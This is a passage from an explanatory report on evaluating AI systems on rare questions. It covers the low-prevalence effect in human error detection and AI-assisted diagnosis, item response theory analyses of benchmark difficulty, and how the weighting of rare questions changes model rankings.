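The function $z$ converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the mean of a bell curve, so $z(0.5)$ is 0 and $z(0.84)$ is about 1. Sensitivity, $d'$, measures how well someone can tell targets from everything else, and is 0 for someone who is guessing. The criterion, $c$, is higher for people who want more evidence before they say "present".

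The rates Evans and colleagues report give a criterion of −0.28 in the test session and 0.16 in ordinary work, so the radiologists required more evidence when cancer was rare. Sensitivity (d′) was also lower in ordinary work, at 1.37 versus 1.79. With only 50 cases of each kind, chance could easily explain the difference in sensitivity, but probably not the change in criterion.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared searches in which about half of the images had a target with searches in which few did, usually 2–5%. When targets were rare, people needed stronger evidence before reporting one. Their criterion was 1.8 standard deviations stricter, a very large effect. Their sensitivity, the ability to tell images with a target from images without one, was only 0.13 standard deviations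 lower, and that difference was not significant. The criterion shifted about as much for professionals as for novices. The true average shift may be smaller than 1.8, since small studies reported the largest shifts and more than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

People also stop searching sooner. Kunar describes an eye-movement study in which people looked at fewer places when targets were rare, and more often failed to look at the target.

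Demanding more evidence of something rare is usually sensible. Suppose that a share $p$ of a system's answers are wrong, and that a checker wants to make as few mistakes as possible. The checker should reject an answer only if the warning signs are at least

$$\frac{1-p}{p}$$

times as likely to accompany a wrong answer as a right one. System A, the invented service from earlier sections, gets 6.35% of all questions wrong, so the ratio is about 15. On tail questions, half of its answers are wrong and the ratio is 1, which means that any evidence of error, however slight, is enough. Someone who applies the overall standard to tail questions will accept many wrong answers that they had good reason to doubt. If missing an error does more harm than rejecting a right answer, as with cancer, the standard should be lower still.

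### Why feedback can make checking worse

Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion shifted by about one standard deviation more in experiments that told people after every image whether they were right. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that "absent" was correct, so people learn to expect no target. Caruso and colleagues also describe a study of road hazards in which the low-prevalence effect appeared only when people received feedback.

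This is compatible with Jones and colleagues' finding that feedback made people warier of a language model that was always wrong, because people learn from feedback mostly about the most common outcome. When people search for rare targets, that outcome is finding nothing.

Chatbot users get little feedback on rare facts, so their standards may shift less than those of people in the laboratory. But radiologists don't get immediate feedback in everyday screening either, and those in the hospital study still missed many cancers. They already knew cancer was rare, and users who expect a chatbot to be right may start with a similar bias.

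### When a computer helps with the search

Computer-aided detection is software that marks suspicious areas on a medical image. Kunar tested it in two experiments, each with 20 untrained participants, who searched sets of 1,000 mammograms, 100 of which contained a cancer. The software marked 60 of the cancers correctly, marked the wrong place on 20 of the images with cancer, and marked nothing on the other 20. It also marked a quarter of the normal images.

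| Experiment | When participants saw the marks | Cancers missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Together with the image | 26% |
| 1 | Only if they asked | 32% |
| 2 | Together with the image | 29% |
| 2 | After giving a first answer | 21% |

When the marks appeared together with the image in the second experiment, people missed only 6% of the cancers that the software had marked correctly. They missed 29% of all cancers, so they must have missed at least 40% of the others. Earlier experiments by Kunar and colleagues had included searches without software, and people missed more cancers when the software failed than when they had no software. They apparently relied on the software to do the searching, as the participants in the flight simulation had relied on automation to watch for malfunctions.

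Making the help optional reduced false alarms from 30% to 17% but led to more missed cancers. Participants asked to see the marks on 34% of images, and they were not significantly more likely to ask when the image contained a cancer. If chatbot users behaved similarly, they would not press a "check this answer" button for most answers, including most of the wrong ones.

Asking people to answer before they saw the marks reduced misses without increasing false alarms. It helped most when the software marked the wrong place, but part of this benefit may come from the scoring. Participants said only whether a cancer was present, not where it was, so if a mark in the wrong place persuaded someone to change "absent" to "present", the cancer counted as found. People spent about 1.25 seconds on their first look and half a second on their second, so they were probably not searching again.

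Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, replaced the marks with a written message beside the image. Their four experiments had 152 participants in total, and a tenth of the images again showed cancer. The software flagged two thirds of the cancers and a third of the normal images. Its alert was "Cancer Present" or the less certain "Cancer Likely". For images it did not flag, it showed no message, "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely".

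People missed more cancers when the software had not flagged them, and this effect was larger when every image carried a message. An explicit all-clear therefore seems to do more harm than showing no message. The version that displayed "Cancer Present" on suspicious images and nothing on the rest led to the fewest misses, with no significant difference in false alarms. In the experiment that used only "Cancer Likely" alerts, people missed more of the flagged cancers than of the unflagged ones, and this result remains unexplained. If the main finding applies to text, a chatbot that labelled most of its answers "verified" could make users less likely to catch its errors than one that flagged only the doubtful answers.

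Computer help can still increase the total number of cancers found, even if people become more likely to miss the ones it overlooks. Patterson and Kunar cite research in which an AI system working as a supporting reader did as well as a second human reader, and sometimes better.

### An AI system that favours a rare disease

A system can also make errors with an obvious pattern. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) studied class imbalance, where some outcomes are much more common than others in a system's training data. They trained one model on equal numbers of cases of the common cold, influenza and dengue fever. They trained another on data that was about 90% dengue cases, and it diagnosed dengue too often as a result.

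Forty-six people in the UK diagnosed 60 fictitious patients with help from each model. For each patient, they read a list of symptoms, chose a disease, saw the model's advice and could then change their answer. The researchers had told them that dengue was very rare in Europe.

| | Balanced model | Dengue-heavy model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong at first, switched to the model's correct answer | 55% | 12% |
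| Right at first, rejected the model's wrong answer | 58% | 75% |

People relied too little on the dengue-heavy model, which is evidence that users don't simply trust whatever a system tells them. They seem to have noticed that it kept suggesting dengue, and they rejected much of its good advice along with the bad. Some of this caution was reasonable, because much of the model's correct advice was probably also "dengue", a diagnosis they had good reason to doubt. Yet over time they chose dengue more often in their own initial diagnoses, before they saw the model's advice. The researchers had not planned this analysis of changes over time, so it needs repeating.

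The experiment made errors unusually easy to notice. The researchers selected cases so that each model's advice was right exactly half the time, although the models were 82% and 73% accurate in testing. Repeated diagnoses of a rare disease are also easy to notice. A model that learned mostly from common diseases would tend to mistake rare diseases for common ones, and a wrong diagnosis of a cold would look much like the many correct diagnoses of colds.

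### Remedies and their cost in false alarms

Several obvious remedies have failed to reduce the low-prevalence effect, including showing people which parts of the image they had not yet looked at, filming them as they searched and making them wait before responding (listed in Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*). Having two people search the same images reduced the effect in one study but not in another.

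Wolfe and colleagues had more success in 2007 with bursts of frequent targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that this was the only one of their seven remedies that helped people find rare targets. Participants searched 1,000 baggage images without feedback, and 2% of the images contained a target. The researchers interspersed ten blocks of 40 images in which half had a target, and told people after each image whether they were right. People then missed rare targets no more often than frequent ones. But they raised more false alarms, and their sensitivity stayed about the same. The effect of a burst fades within a few dozen images, so the bursts have to be repeated.

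Chen and Howe tested whether it was better to use staff time for a second reader or for searching extra images that contained targets. In the first arrangement, two people searched each image and a third settled disagreements. In the second, one person searched each image and used the time saved to search extra images that always had a target, which raised the share of images with targets from 4% to 44%. With blurry discs that resembled tumours, people probably found more targets under the second arrangement, but false alarms nearly tripled, to about 20%. People did not get better at telling targets from non-targets, and Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial.

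Becker and colleagues got better results by scattering probes, images that always contained a target, through a search for letters. In their first experiment, they added 50 probes to 250 ordinary images, a tenth of which contained a target. After each probe, the screen showed people where the target was. People found more of the rare targets in the ordinary images, and false alarms stayed below about 2%. In an experiment with two targets, the letters T and O, one letter appeared in 80% of the probes. People's hit rate for that letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Their hit rate for the other letter rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which was not a significant change. When a letter never appeared in the probes, the probes did not help people find it.

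These results differ partly because the targets were different. A T is easy to tell from an L once someone looks at it, so a person who expects more Ts can find them without many false alarms. A blurry disc on a noisy background is hard to identify even up close, so a person who expects more discs will also report more that are not there.

The hospital study shows how many extra false alarms could come with finding more rare cases. If its miss and false-alarm rates applied to 10,000 women, 30 of whom had cancer, radiologists who switched from their ordinary standard to the one they used in the test session would find about five more cancers and raise about 700 more false alarms. These rates come from a hand-picked set of cases, so the real numbers could be quite different. The extra false alarms may be worth accepting when looking for cancer, but they might not be for someone reviewing a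 chatbot's answers about minor historical figures.

### How far the comparison applies to text

None of these experiments asked people to find errors in written answers. A tumour or a gun has features that people can learn to recognise, but a wrong date looks like a right one. Probes may therefore be of limited use to reviewers of text. Reviewers given answers with planted wrong dates might learn to check dates closely but still overlook invented quotations.

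Knowledge matters even more. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who were unsure of their own answer accepted false arguments almost as often as true ones. In signal detection terms, their sensitivity was close to zero, and a person with no sensitivity gains nothing from becoming more suspicious. Suppose such a person checks 1,000 of System A's tail answers, half of which are wrong, and rejects 300. They would reject about 150 wrong answers and 150 right ones, so about half of the remaining answers would still be wrong.

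A person checking text has one advantage over a radiologist, because unusual questions often look unusual before anyone has judged the answer. A random batch of 1,000 answers from System A would contain about 64 errors, while 1,000 tail answers would contain about 500. If reviewers checked the tail separately, errors would no longer be rare, so the low-prevalence effect should mostly disappear. Reviewers would still need to know or look up the right answers.

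Changing the question might also help. Becker and colleagues describe an experiment in which people picked the item that most resembled the target instead of saying whether a target was present. This eliminated the low-prevalence effect, but the effect returned in another study when people then had to decide whether the item they had picked was really a target. A reviewer of text could pick the statement most likely to be wrong and check it against a source instead of relying on their own impression.

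## What item response theory shows about benchmark scores

A benchmark of mostly easy questions can make two models look almost equal when one is much better at hard questions. Item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that examiners have long used for school tests, shows how large this effect can be. IRT estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the test-takers from the same table of right and wrong answers, so nobody has to judge which questions are hard. But hard questions are not always rare, so IRT alone cannot show whether a model fails on rare questions despite a good score.

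### Estimating ability and difficulty together

IRT calls each test question an item. Its simplest version, the one-parameter model, is the exam formula that fits Dreyfuss and Raux's theory of how people judge AI systems. If a language model has ability $\theta$ and an item has difficulty $b$, then

$$P(\text{correct}) = \text{logistic}(\theta - b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}.$$

A model has a 50% chance of getting an item right if the item's difficulty equals the model's ability. The chance is 73% if the item is one unit easier and 95% if it is three units easier.

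The data are a table with a row for each model and a column for each item, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The models' abilities and the items' difficulties are unknown, so a computer starts with guesses for both and calculates how likely each answer would be. If a model got more items right than the guesses imply, the computer raises its estimate of that model's ability. If fewer models solved an item than the guesses imply, it raises its estimate of that item's difficulty. It repeats these adjustments until the whole table is as probable as possible. *Item Response Theory* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes two main versions of this method. One estimates a separate ability for every test-taker, and the other treats the test-takers as a random sample and estimates how ability varies in the population they come from.

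The share of models that fail an item is a simpler measure of difficulty, but it depends on which models took the test. If half of a group of weak models fail one item and half of a group of strong models fail another, the second item is harder. IRT accounts for this, as long as both groups took some of the same items. Its predictions depend only on the difference between a model's ability and an item's difficulty, so adding 1 to every ability and difficulty would leave them unchanged. Researchers therefore fix the scale by convention, for example by setting the average ability to zero.

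The two-parameter model adds discrimination, $a$, which measures how sharply an item separates strong models from weak ones:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \text{logistic}\big(a(\theta - b)\big).$$

Suppose one model's ability is one unit below an item's difficulty and another's is one unit above it. Their chances of success are 38% and 62% if $a$ is 0.5, and 12% and 88% if $a$ is 2.

When every model answers every item, the one-parameter model ranks the models in the same order as their raw scores and changes only the distances between them, because its estimate of ability depends only on the number of right answers. The two-parameter model can change the order, because it gives more weight to items with high discrimination. But those weights may not carry over to a new version of a test. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares estimates for MGSM, a set of school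 mathematics problems in several languages. The discrimination estimates for the same problems in two languages had an average correlation of only 0.10.

### How easy items hide a gap

Suppose a test has 80 easy items (difficulty −1) and 20 hard ones (difficulty 4). The table shows the scores the one-parameter model predicts for two language models, with abilities of 2 and 3.

| | Ability 2 | Ability 3 | Gap in points |
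|---|---|---|---|
| 80 easy items | 95.3% | 98.2% | 2.9 |
| 20 hard items | 11.9% | 26.9% | 15.0 |
| All 100 items | 78.6% | 83.9% | 5.3 |

The stronger model is 15 points better on the hard items, but its overall score is only about 5 points higher because four fifths of the items are easy. On a test with 20 easy items and 80 hard ones, the same two models would be 12.6 points apart. Readers also can't tell from the overall scores that both models fail on most of the hard items.

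Differences in percentage points can understate how much easy items matter. The weaker model gets 4.7% of the easy items wrong and the stronger model 1.8%, so someone who asks only easy questions would see 2.6 times as many errors from the weaker one.

### Choosing items near a model's ability

If a model is almost certain to get an item right, its answer tells an evaluator little about its ability. Statisticians measure how much an answer reveals by the item's information. In the one-parameter model, this is

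$$I = p(1-p),$$

where $p$ is the model's chance of getting the item right. Information is highest, at 0.25, when $p$ is one half. For the model with an ability of 3, each easy item has an information of 0.018 and each hard one 0.197. An item with a difficulty of 3 would therefore reveal as much as 14 of the easy ones. The information of all 100 items adds up to 5.3, so 22 items with a difficulty of 3 would measure this model's ability slightly more precisely than the whole test. In the two-parameter model, information is $a^2p(1-p)$, which favours items with high discrimination.

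Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, used this to give each model its own test. They first estimated difficulty and discrimination from published results for 102 models on six benchmarks. Their method, Fluid Benchmarking, gives a new model one item at a time. After each answer, it updates its estimate of the model's ability and picks the remaining item that is most informative at that level. A right answer generally leads to a harder item and a wrong answer to an easier one.

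They tried the method on six open models, using 61 to 94 versions of each saved during training. To test whether the results held beyond one benchmark, they used a model's result on one benchmark to predict its rank on another that tests a similar ability. The table shows how many places off the predicted rank was, on average.

| Items in the test | Random items, share correct | Random items, IRT ability | Fluid Benchmarking |
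|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| 50 | 15.2 | 11.1 | 8.8 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |

Ten items chosen by Fluid Benchmarking predicted a model's rank almost as well as 500 random ones. The method also made scores fluctuate much less from one saved version of a model to the next. A random 100-item test had an average of 0.75 items with a wrong answer in the key, compared with 0.01 for Fluid Benchmarking, probably because faulty items tend to have low discrimination. The advantage in predicting ranks nearly disappears with 500 items, so the method is most useful when testing is expensive.

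This saving makes occasional failures easier to miss. As a model improves, Fluid Benchmarking stops giving it easy items and uses the formula to predict how it would do on them. Suppose a model does as well on items near its level as any model with an ability of 3, but gets 10% of easy items wrong instead of 1.8%. Fluid Benchmarking would give it an ability of about 3 and rank it above a model with an ability of 2. But it would score 77.4% on the 100-item test, below the weaker model's 78.6%, and would make twice as many mistakes as the weaker model for users who mostly ask easy questions.

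Kelly and colleagues found that leading models got 2–4% of very easy questions wrong on a single try and were often inconsistent across similar ones. If strong models fail an item about as often as weak ones do, the item will also have low discrimination, which makes Fluid Benchmarking even less likely to select it. The rank comparison would not reveal the problem, because it tests whether models are in roughly the right order, not how often each one fails on easy questions.

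Fluid Benchmarking also has trouble with the hardest items. Hofmann and colleagues point out that items none of the original 102 models solved all receive essentially the same maximum difficulty. A much stronger model would soon reach these items, and the method could not rank them by difficulty. Its estimates therefore need regular updates with results from newer models.

### How difficulty varies across 25 benchmarks

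In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) used IRT to examine 25 popular benchmarks in subjects including mathematics, programming, science and medicine. For 21 of them, they ran 12 open models of widely varying ability up to 32 times on each question. For the other four, which test AI agents, they used published results from 15 to 66 models. They fitted the one-parameter IRT model, with an allowance for guessing on multiple-choice tests, and rescaled the difficulties so that each benchmark's easiest item is 0 and its hardest is 1. Twelve models is a small number, but when any one was left out, the new difficulty estimates had an average correlation of 0.99 with the originals, and the lowest was 0.91.

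**The mismatch distance.** A benchmark score is an average over items, so it gives most weight to the levels of difficulty where the benchmark has most items. To measure how far this weighting is from a target distribution, Sun and colleagues calculate how far they would have to move the items along the scale, on average, to match the target. Mathematicians call this the Wasserstein distance. When the target is an even spread, the distance is

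$$W = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\,z_{(i)} - \frac{i-\tfrac12}{n}\right|,$$

where $n$ is the number of items and $z_{(i)}$ is the difficulty of the $i$-th easiest. The distance is 0 for a perfectly even benchmark. For a large benchmark with nearly all its items at one end of the scale, it is close to 0.5.

This distance limits how much a benchmark can distort a comparison. Let $D_B$ be the gap between two models' scores on the benchmark and $D_\mu$ the gap they would have if the items followed the target distribution. Then

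$$|D_B - D_\mu| \le L\,W.$$

Here $L$ is the fastest rate at which the gap between the two models changes as items get harder. If the gap under the target distribution is larger than $LW$, the benchmark must rank the models correctly.

The item difficulties in the invented 100-item test are a distance of 0.34 from an even spread between −1 and 4. With an even spread, the two models would be 15.7 points apart instead of 5.3, a distortion of about 10 points. $L$ is about 0.46 for these models, which allows a distortion of up to 16 points, so the bound holds but is not tight. Evaluators rarely know $L$ for real models, because estimating it requires the models' accuracy at every level of difficulty.

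A model can answer the same question correctly on one try and wrongly on the next, which adds to the uncertainty. In a version of the bound that holds with 95% probability, this random variation could add almost 9 more points of error on a 30-question exam with 32 tries per question.

The inequality allows a benchmark to rank two language models in the wrong order, but this cannot happen under the one-parameter model that Sun and colleagues use to estimate difficulty. In that model, the language model with the higher ability is more likely to get each item right, so it has the higher expected score on any mix of items. The order can change only if each language model is better at some levels of difficulty, just as System A and its rival were each better at some levels of frequency.

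Ideally, the difficulty of a benchmark's items would match that of the questions a system will face in use. For evaluators who have no information about those questions, Sun and colleagues propose spreading items evenly across the difficulty scale. Suppose one model beats another by an average of 10 points across the scale, but the whole advantage lies in the hardest tenth, where one model gets everything right and the other everything wrong. A benchmark with 2% of its items there would show an advantage of 2 points, while an evenly spread benchmark would show all 10. Sun and colleagues prove that an even spread is the only distribution that shows the full average advantage wherever on the scale it lies.

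They don't claim that an even spread is always best. An evaluator who knows how people use a system should choose other weights. Whether a spread counts as even also depends on the easiest and hardest items, which set the ends of the scale. If a perfectly even benchmark with many items gains one item that is twice as far from the easiest as the previous hardest was, all the old items fall in the lower half of the scale. The mismatch distance then rises from 0 to about 0.25, although the benchmark has hardly changed.

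A benchmark can also have no items in some range of difficulty. Sun and colleagues prove that if a model improves only within a range no wider than the benchmark's largest such gap, the score may not change, however often the evaluator repeats the test. A wider range must contain at least one item, so enough repetitions will eventually reveal the improvement. Missing the improvement entirely is a worst case. A real model that improves on items of one difficulty will probably also improve on slightly easier and harder ones, which the benchmark may include.

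The table shows the results for eight of the benchmarks. A distance or gap of 0.10 is a tenth of the range from the easiest item to the hardest.

| Benchmark | Subject | Items | Mismatch distance | Largest gap | Five largest gaps combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | School science | 4,241 | 0.178 | 0.045 | 0.175 |
| MATH-500 | Mathematics | 500 | 0.164 | 0.058 | 0.175 |
| MedQA | Medical exams | 1,273 | 0.157 | 0.042 | 0.178 |
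| HumanEval | Programming | 164 | 0.148 | 0.165 | 0.423 |
| AMC23 | Mathematics | 40 | 0.089 | 0.217 | 0.539 |
| AIME26 | Mathematics | 30 | 0.085 | 0.119 | 0.507 |
| OlympiadBench | Mathematics | 675 | 0.064 | 0.048 | 0.142 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Agent tasks | 45 | 0.036 | 0.113 | 0.363 |

Ten of the 25 benchmarks had a mismatch distance of at least 0.10, and eight had a gap of at least 0.10. Large benchmarks such as ScienceQA have few wide gaps, but their items are spread very unevenly across the scale. Small ones such as AMC23 have wide gaps partly because they have so few items. Size doesn't fully explain the gaps, because the largest one was typically almost four times as wide as it would be if the same number of items were scattered at random across the scale.

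These results show that many benchmark scores favour some levels of difficulty over others, but not that they favour easy questions. The mismatch distance is the same for a benchmark with too many easy items as for its mirror image with too many hard ones. To show that easy questions inflate a score, an evaluator would have to compare the difficulty of the benchmark's items with that of the questions people actually ask.

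Sun and colleagues also tested whether evening out the difficulty of a benchmark's items makes it rank models better. They did this by removing items from each of eight mathematics benchmarks, then compared each benchmark's ranking of the 12 models with their average ranking on the other seven. The average correlation rose from 0.890 to 0.930, while removing the same number of items at random left it at 0.895. About 60% of the improvement came from one benchmark, Minerva-Math, whose correlation rose from 0.601 to 0.790. Three of the eight did not improve. Evening out difficulty can therefore help a benchmark whose ranking disagrees with the others, but it made little difference to most of these.

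### Filling gaps with new items

To fill gaps, Sun and colleagues designed BenchFill, which uses a language model to rewrite existing items. BenchFill starts with the items on either side of a gap and prompts the language model for harder or easier variants. It then gives these to the 12 models whose abilities are already known. Their answers show how difficult each variant is, and the variants closest to the middle of the gap become the starting point for the next round. Another AI model checks that the answers are correct, and at least three people review each item that BenchFill selects.

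Adding three items to each of eight benchmarks reduced the combined width of the three largest gaps by 21–39%. The average reduction was 32.7%, close to the 35.1% that perfectly placed items would achieve. A simpler method that produced the same number of variants without the repeated rounds reduced the width by 17.5%. Sun and colleagues have also released longer versions of four mathematics tests, including AMC23, which grew from 40 items to 80.

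BenchFill can make a benchmark cover more levels of difficulty, but its items are variants of existing ones and follow their style and format, so it would not add many unfamiliar subjects or unusual kinds of request. A benchmark that leaves out obscure facts would probably still leave them out after BenchFill had filled every gap in difficulty.

### Difficulty and rarity

All this work measures how hard a question is for models, not how often people ask it, which is its main limitation for rare questions. The two are only loosely related. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compared models' performance on 557 factual questions with the number of Wikipedia language editions that have an article on the subject. The correlation was 0.50, so this measure of fame accounted for about a quarter of the variation. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a test of Dutch word puzzles, models did better when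 the answer was a common word (a correlation of 0.45) or had a popular Wikipedia page (0.25).

Word rarity explains little of how difficult an MMLU question is. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, estimated the difficulty of all 14,042 MMLU items from the answers of 1,000 open models. They then tried to predict it from nine features of each question's text, including how rare its words were and how many names it contained. Together, the features explained less than 4% of the variation in difficulty. Software given the whole question and its answer options predicted only about 13%. Rare words are not the same as rare queries, but this suggests evaluators cannot find MMLU's hard items just by looking for unusual wording.

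A rare answer may also make a multiple-choice item hard when the wrong options are better known, which *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports is often the case. A model that leans towards famous names will get such an item wrong, but it might do well on an equally obscure answer among equally obscure alternatives. The link between an answer's rarity and an item's difficulty may be even weaker for people. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) reports that how common the right answer was in large collections of text, relative to the wrong ones, did not predict which questions students found difficult in two university subjects.

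Evaluators also can't rely on human ratings of difficulty to find the items that models often get wrong. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) used results from more than 4,000 models on each of six benchmarks to compare IRT difficulty with measures of human difficulty, such as school grade and the number of steps in a solution. Most of the correlations were weak, and some were negative. The number of steps had a correlation of 0.49 with IRT difficulty on one set of mathematics problems and −0.08 on another. Many of these measures are only rough signs of what people find hard, and the study did not have people answer the questions, so its results don't show that models fail on different questions from people.

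### Models with equal scores and different weaknesses

The one- and two-parameter models both place all language models on a single ability scale. They predict that a language model with higher ability is more likely to get each item right than one with lower ability. They therefore can't represent a language model that is strong overall but has an unusual weakness, such as medieval history or messages typed in a regional script.

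Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, used a version of IRT that allows for such weaknesses. It gives every model $j$ a position $z_j$ on a map and every item $i$ a position $w_i$, and makes success less likely the further apart they are:

$$\ln\frac{P_{ij}}{1-P_{ij}} = \theta_j - b_i - \lVert z_j - w_i\rVert.$$

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. Without the last term, this is the one-parameter model.

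Researchers fitted an item response theory model to the answers of 1,348 language models on 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard. Two of the language models, versions of Phi and DeepSeek, answered 3,253 and 3,239 items correctly, but on 2,158 items, more than a third of the total, one was right and the other wrong. Someone choosing between them by overall score would not see that Phi scored 92% on questions about the order of adjectives and 22% on questions about geometric shapes, while DeepSeek scored 56% on both.

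Many of the differences came from the form of the answer. On a set of 250 logic puzzles, a model called BgGPT got all 122 items right when the correct answer was "Yes" and all 128 wrong when it was "No". Another, Hebrew-Gemma, did the reverse. Both scored about 50% because each was biased towards one answer. When Luo and colleagues estimated each model's tendency to do better on particular answers and removed it from the scores, half of the models moved by at least 61 places in the ranking. Phi fell from 396th to 814th, and DeepSeek rose from 344th to 97th.

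The new ranking is not necessarily more accurate. In a separate test, Luo and colleagues compared scores based on the letter of an option with scores based on its full text. Removing the answer effect from the letter-based scores lowered the correlation between the two rankings from 0.98 to 0.88 for 17 models. The study is good evidence that equal scores can hide different weaknesses, but it doesn't show that models differ in how well they handle rare subjects.

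Other researchers have found that a single scale works fairly well. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) argues that one scale may be adequate because all language models learn by predicting text from the internet. When Sun and colleagues compared the one- and two-parameter models, a standard test that penalises extra complexity favoured the one-parameter model for 21 of 25 benchmarks. Versions with two or three kinds of ability mostly failed to give stable results. Most benchmarks had only 12 language models, so this was expected and does not mean that those models all have the same strengths.

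Paquin and Jain had enough models to estimate separate abilities for the science and mathematics questions in MMLU and for everything else. The two abilities had a correlation of 0.965. That is very high, but small differences matter when models are close together. If someone needed the 50 best models for scientific reasoning and picked them by overall MMLU score, about 11 would be the wrong ones. A single scale can therefore separate strong models from weak ones but still be a poor way to choose a model for a particular job or to find out where it fails.

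### Hard items that are really mistakes

Some items look very hard because the answer key is wrong. The best models get the question right and lose the point, and IRT concludes that the item is beyond them. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for such items using a model with four parameters:

$$P(\text{correct}) = c + (d-c)\,\text{logistic}\big(a(\theta-b)\big).$$

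The floor, $c$, is the chance of success for a very weak model, which may get a multiple-choice item right by guessing. The ceiling, $d$, is the chance for an extremely strong one. The ceiling is close to 1 for an item that is merely hard, since a sufficiently able model would solve it. If the answer key is wrong, the ceiling is low because even the strongest models seem to fail.

Land and Bikel collected answers from 114 models on about 21,000 items from seven benchmarks. They fitted the formula twice to each of the 19,164 usable items, once with the ceiling fixed at 1 and once with it fixed at 0, and flagged the item if a ceiling of 0 fitted the answers better. In one flagged item, the supposedly better answer about business etiquette in Japan stated that women are expected to lead meetings.

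Of the 874 flagged items, 81% had a wrong key or no clear best answer, compared with 3% of the unflagged items. Among the 200 most suspicious items, excluding those with no clear best answer, 95% had a wrong key. GPT-5.4 made these judgments by comparing arguments from several strong models, so the judgments may share the models' mistakes. People who reviewed the top items found that GPT-5.4 caught many errors but sometimes defended a key when the question had no clear answer.

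The method can wrongly flag valid questions, including ones about rare facts. If weak models guess at random and strong models all choose the same plausible wrong answer, the item looks just like one with a faulty key. An obscure fact that strong models confuse with a better-known one could easily produce this pattern. Land and Bikel accept that the models' answers alone cannot distinguish such an item from one with a faulty key, and recommend that people check the flagged items. An evaluator who deleted every flagged item without checking would remove some genuine model failures along with the faulty items, and scores would rise.

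A ceiling slightly below 1 can also represent careless slips, since even the strongest model then sometimes gets the item wrong. But each item's ceiling is the same for all models, so it cannot describe one model that makes more careless mistakes on easy questions than others of equal ability. Fluid Benchmarking is likely to miss this kind of failure.

### Adding query frequency

IRT could be extended to measure how well each model copes with rare questions. Let $r_i$ measure how rare question $i$ is. It could be 0 for a question of typical frequency and rise by 1 each time the number of people who ask it falls by a factor of ten. A simple version would then be

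$$P_{ij} = \text{logistic}(\theta_j - b_i - \gamma_j r_i),$$

where $\gamma_j$ is positive for models that lose more accuracy than average on rare questions and negative for models that lose less. Suppose two models both have an ability of 2, but $\gamma$ is 0.5 for one and −0.5 for the other. On questions of typical frequency with a difficulty of 0, both are right 88% of the time. On questions of the same difficulty that people ask a hundredth as often, one is right 73% of the time and the other 95%.

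To fit this model, an evaluator would need both a table of answers and a measure of how often people ask each question, which usually requires access to the logs of a search engine or chatbot. Counting exact wordings would make an unusual wording of a common question look rare. Counting interest in the subject could make a rare question look common. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* reports that as subjects become more famous, models get much better at naming them but only slightly better at saying when they were founded. A question about the founding year of a famous museum may therefore be rare even though the museum's Wikipedia page is popular.

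The benchmark would also need both easy and hard questions among its rare ones and among its common ones. If all its rare questions involved complicated reasoning, the evaluator could not tell whether rarity or complexity caused the errors. Any benchmark built by collecting questions that models got wrong has this weakness.

Even with such a benchmark, the formula would show only how models differ from each other. If rare questions were equally harder for every model, the difficulty estimates would include the whole effect and every $\gamma_j$ would be zero. To measure that shared effect, the evaluator would have to compare the estimated difficulties of common and rare questions that are otherwise alike. The evaluator could do this by adding query counts to Paquin and Jain's analysis of MMLU, which relates difficulty to features of the text. Neither Paquin and Jain nor Sun and colleagues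 had such counts, so their results don't show how much accuracy models lose as questions become rarer.

Measuring $\gamma$ would also change which items are worth asking. An item provides $p(1-p)$ information about ability and $r^2p(1-p)$ about $\gamma$. Consider a question that people ask a thousandth as often as a typical one and that a model has a 95% chance of answering correctly. It provides 0.05 information about ability, so Fluid Benchmarking would probably not select it, but it provides 0.43 about $\gamma$. A question of typical frequency provides no information about $\gamma$, whatever its difficulty.

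## How to weight and sample an evaluation so that rare questions count

After measuring accuracy on rare questions, an evaluator still has to decide how much those questions should count in the overall score. This decision can reverse the ranking of two systems. It is unavoidable because any average over test questions weights each kind of question, whether or not the evaluator chose the weights.

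### Two systems, five comparisons

System A, the invented service from earlier sections, gets 98% of head questions right, 85% of middle questions and 50% of tail questions. Suppose a rival, System B, gets 96%, 88% and 70%. The table compares them in five ways.

| Measure | System A | System B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic weights (80/15/5) | 93.65% | 93.5% | A |
| Equal weights | 77.7% | 84.7% | B |
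| Worst stratum | 50% | 70% | B |
| A specialist's questions (20/30/50) | 70.1% | 80.6% | B |
| Expected loss if a tail error costs ten times as much | 0.289 | 0.200 | B |

The expected loss is the average cost of errors per question, so lower is better. If $w_s$ is a stratum's share of traffic, $a_s$ the system's accuracy on it and $c_s$ the cost of an error there, then

$$L = \sum_s w_s\, c_s\,(1-a_s).$$

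In the table, an error costs 1 on head and middle questions and 10 on tail questions.

The operator of a service can use traffic weights to measure what share of its answers are right. These weights also suit a user who asks the usual mix of questions. System A does better on this measure, but only by 15 right answers in 10,000.

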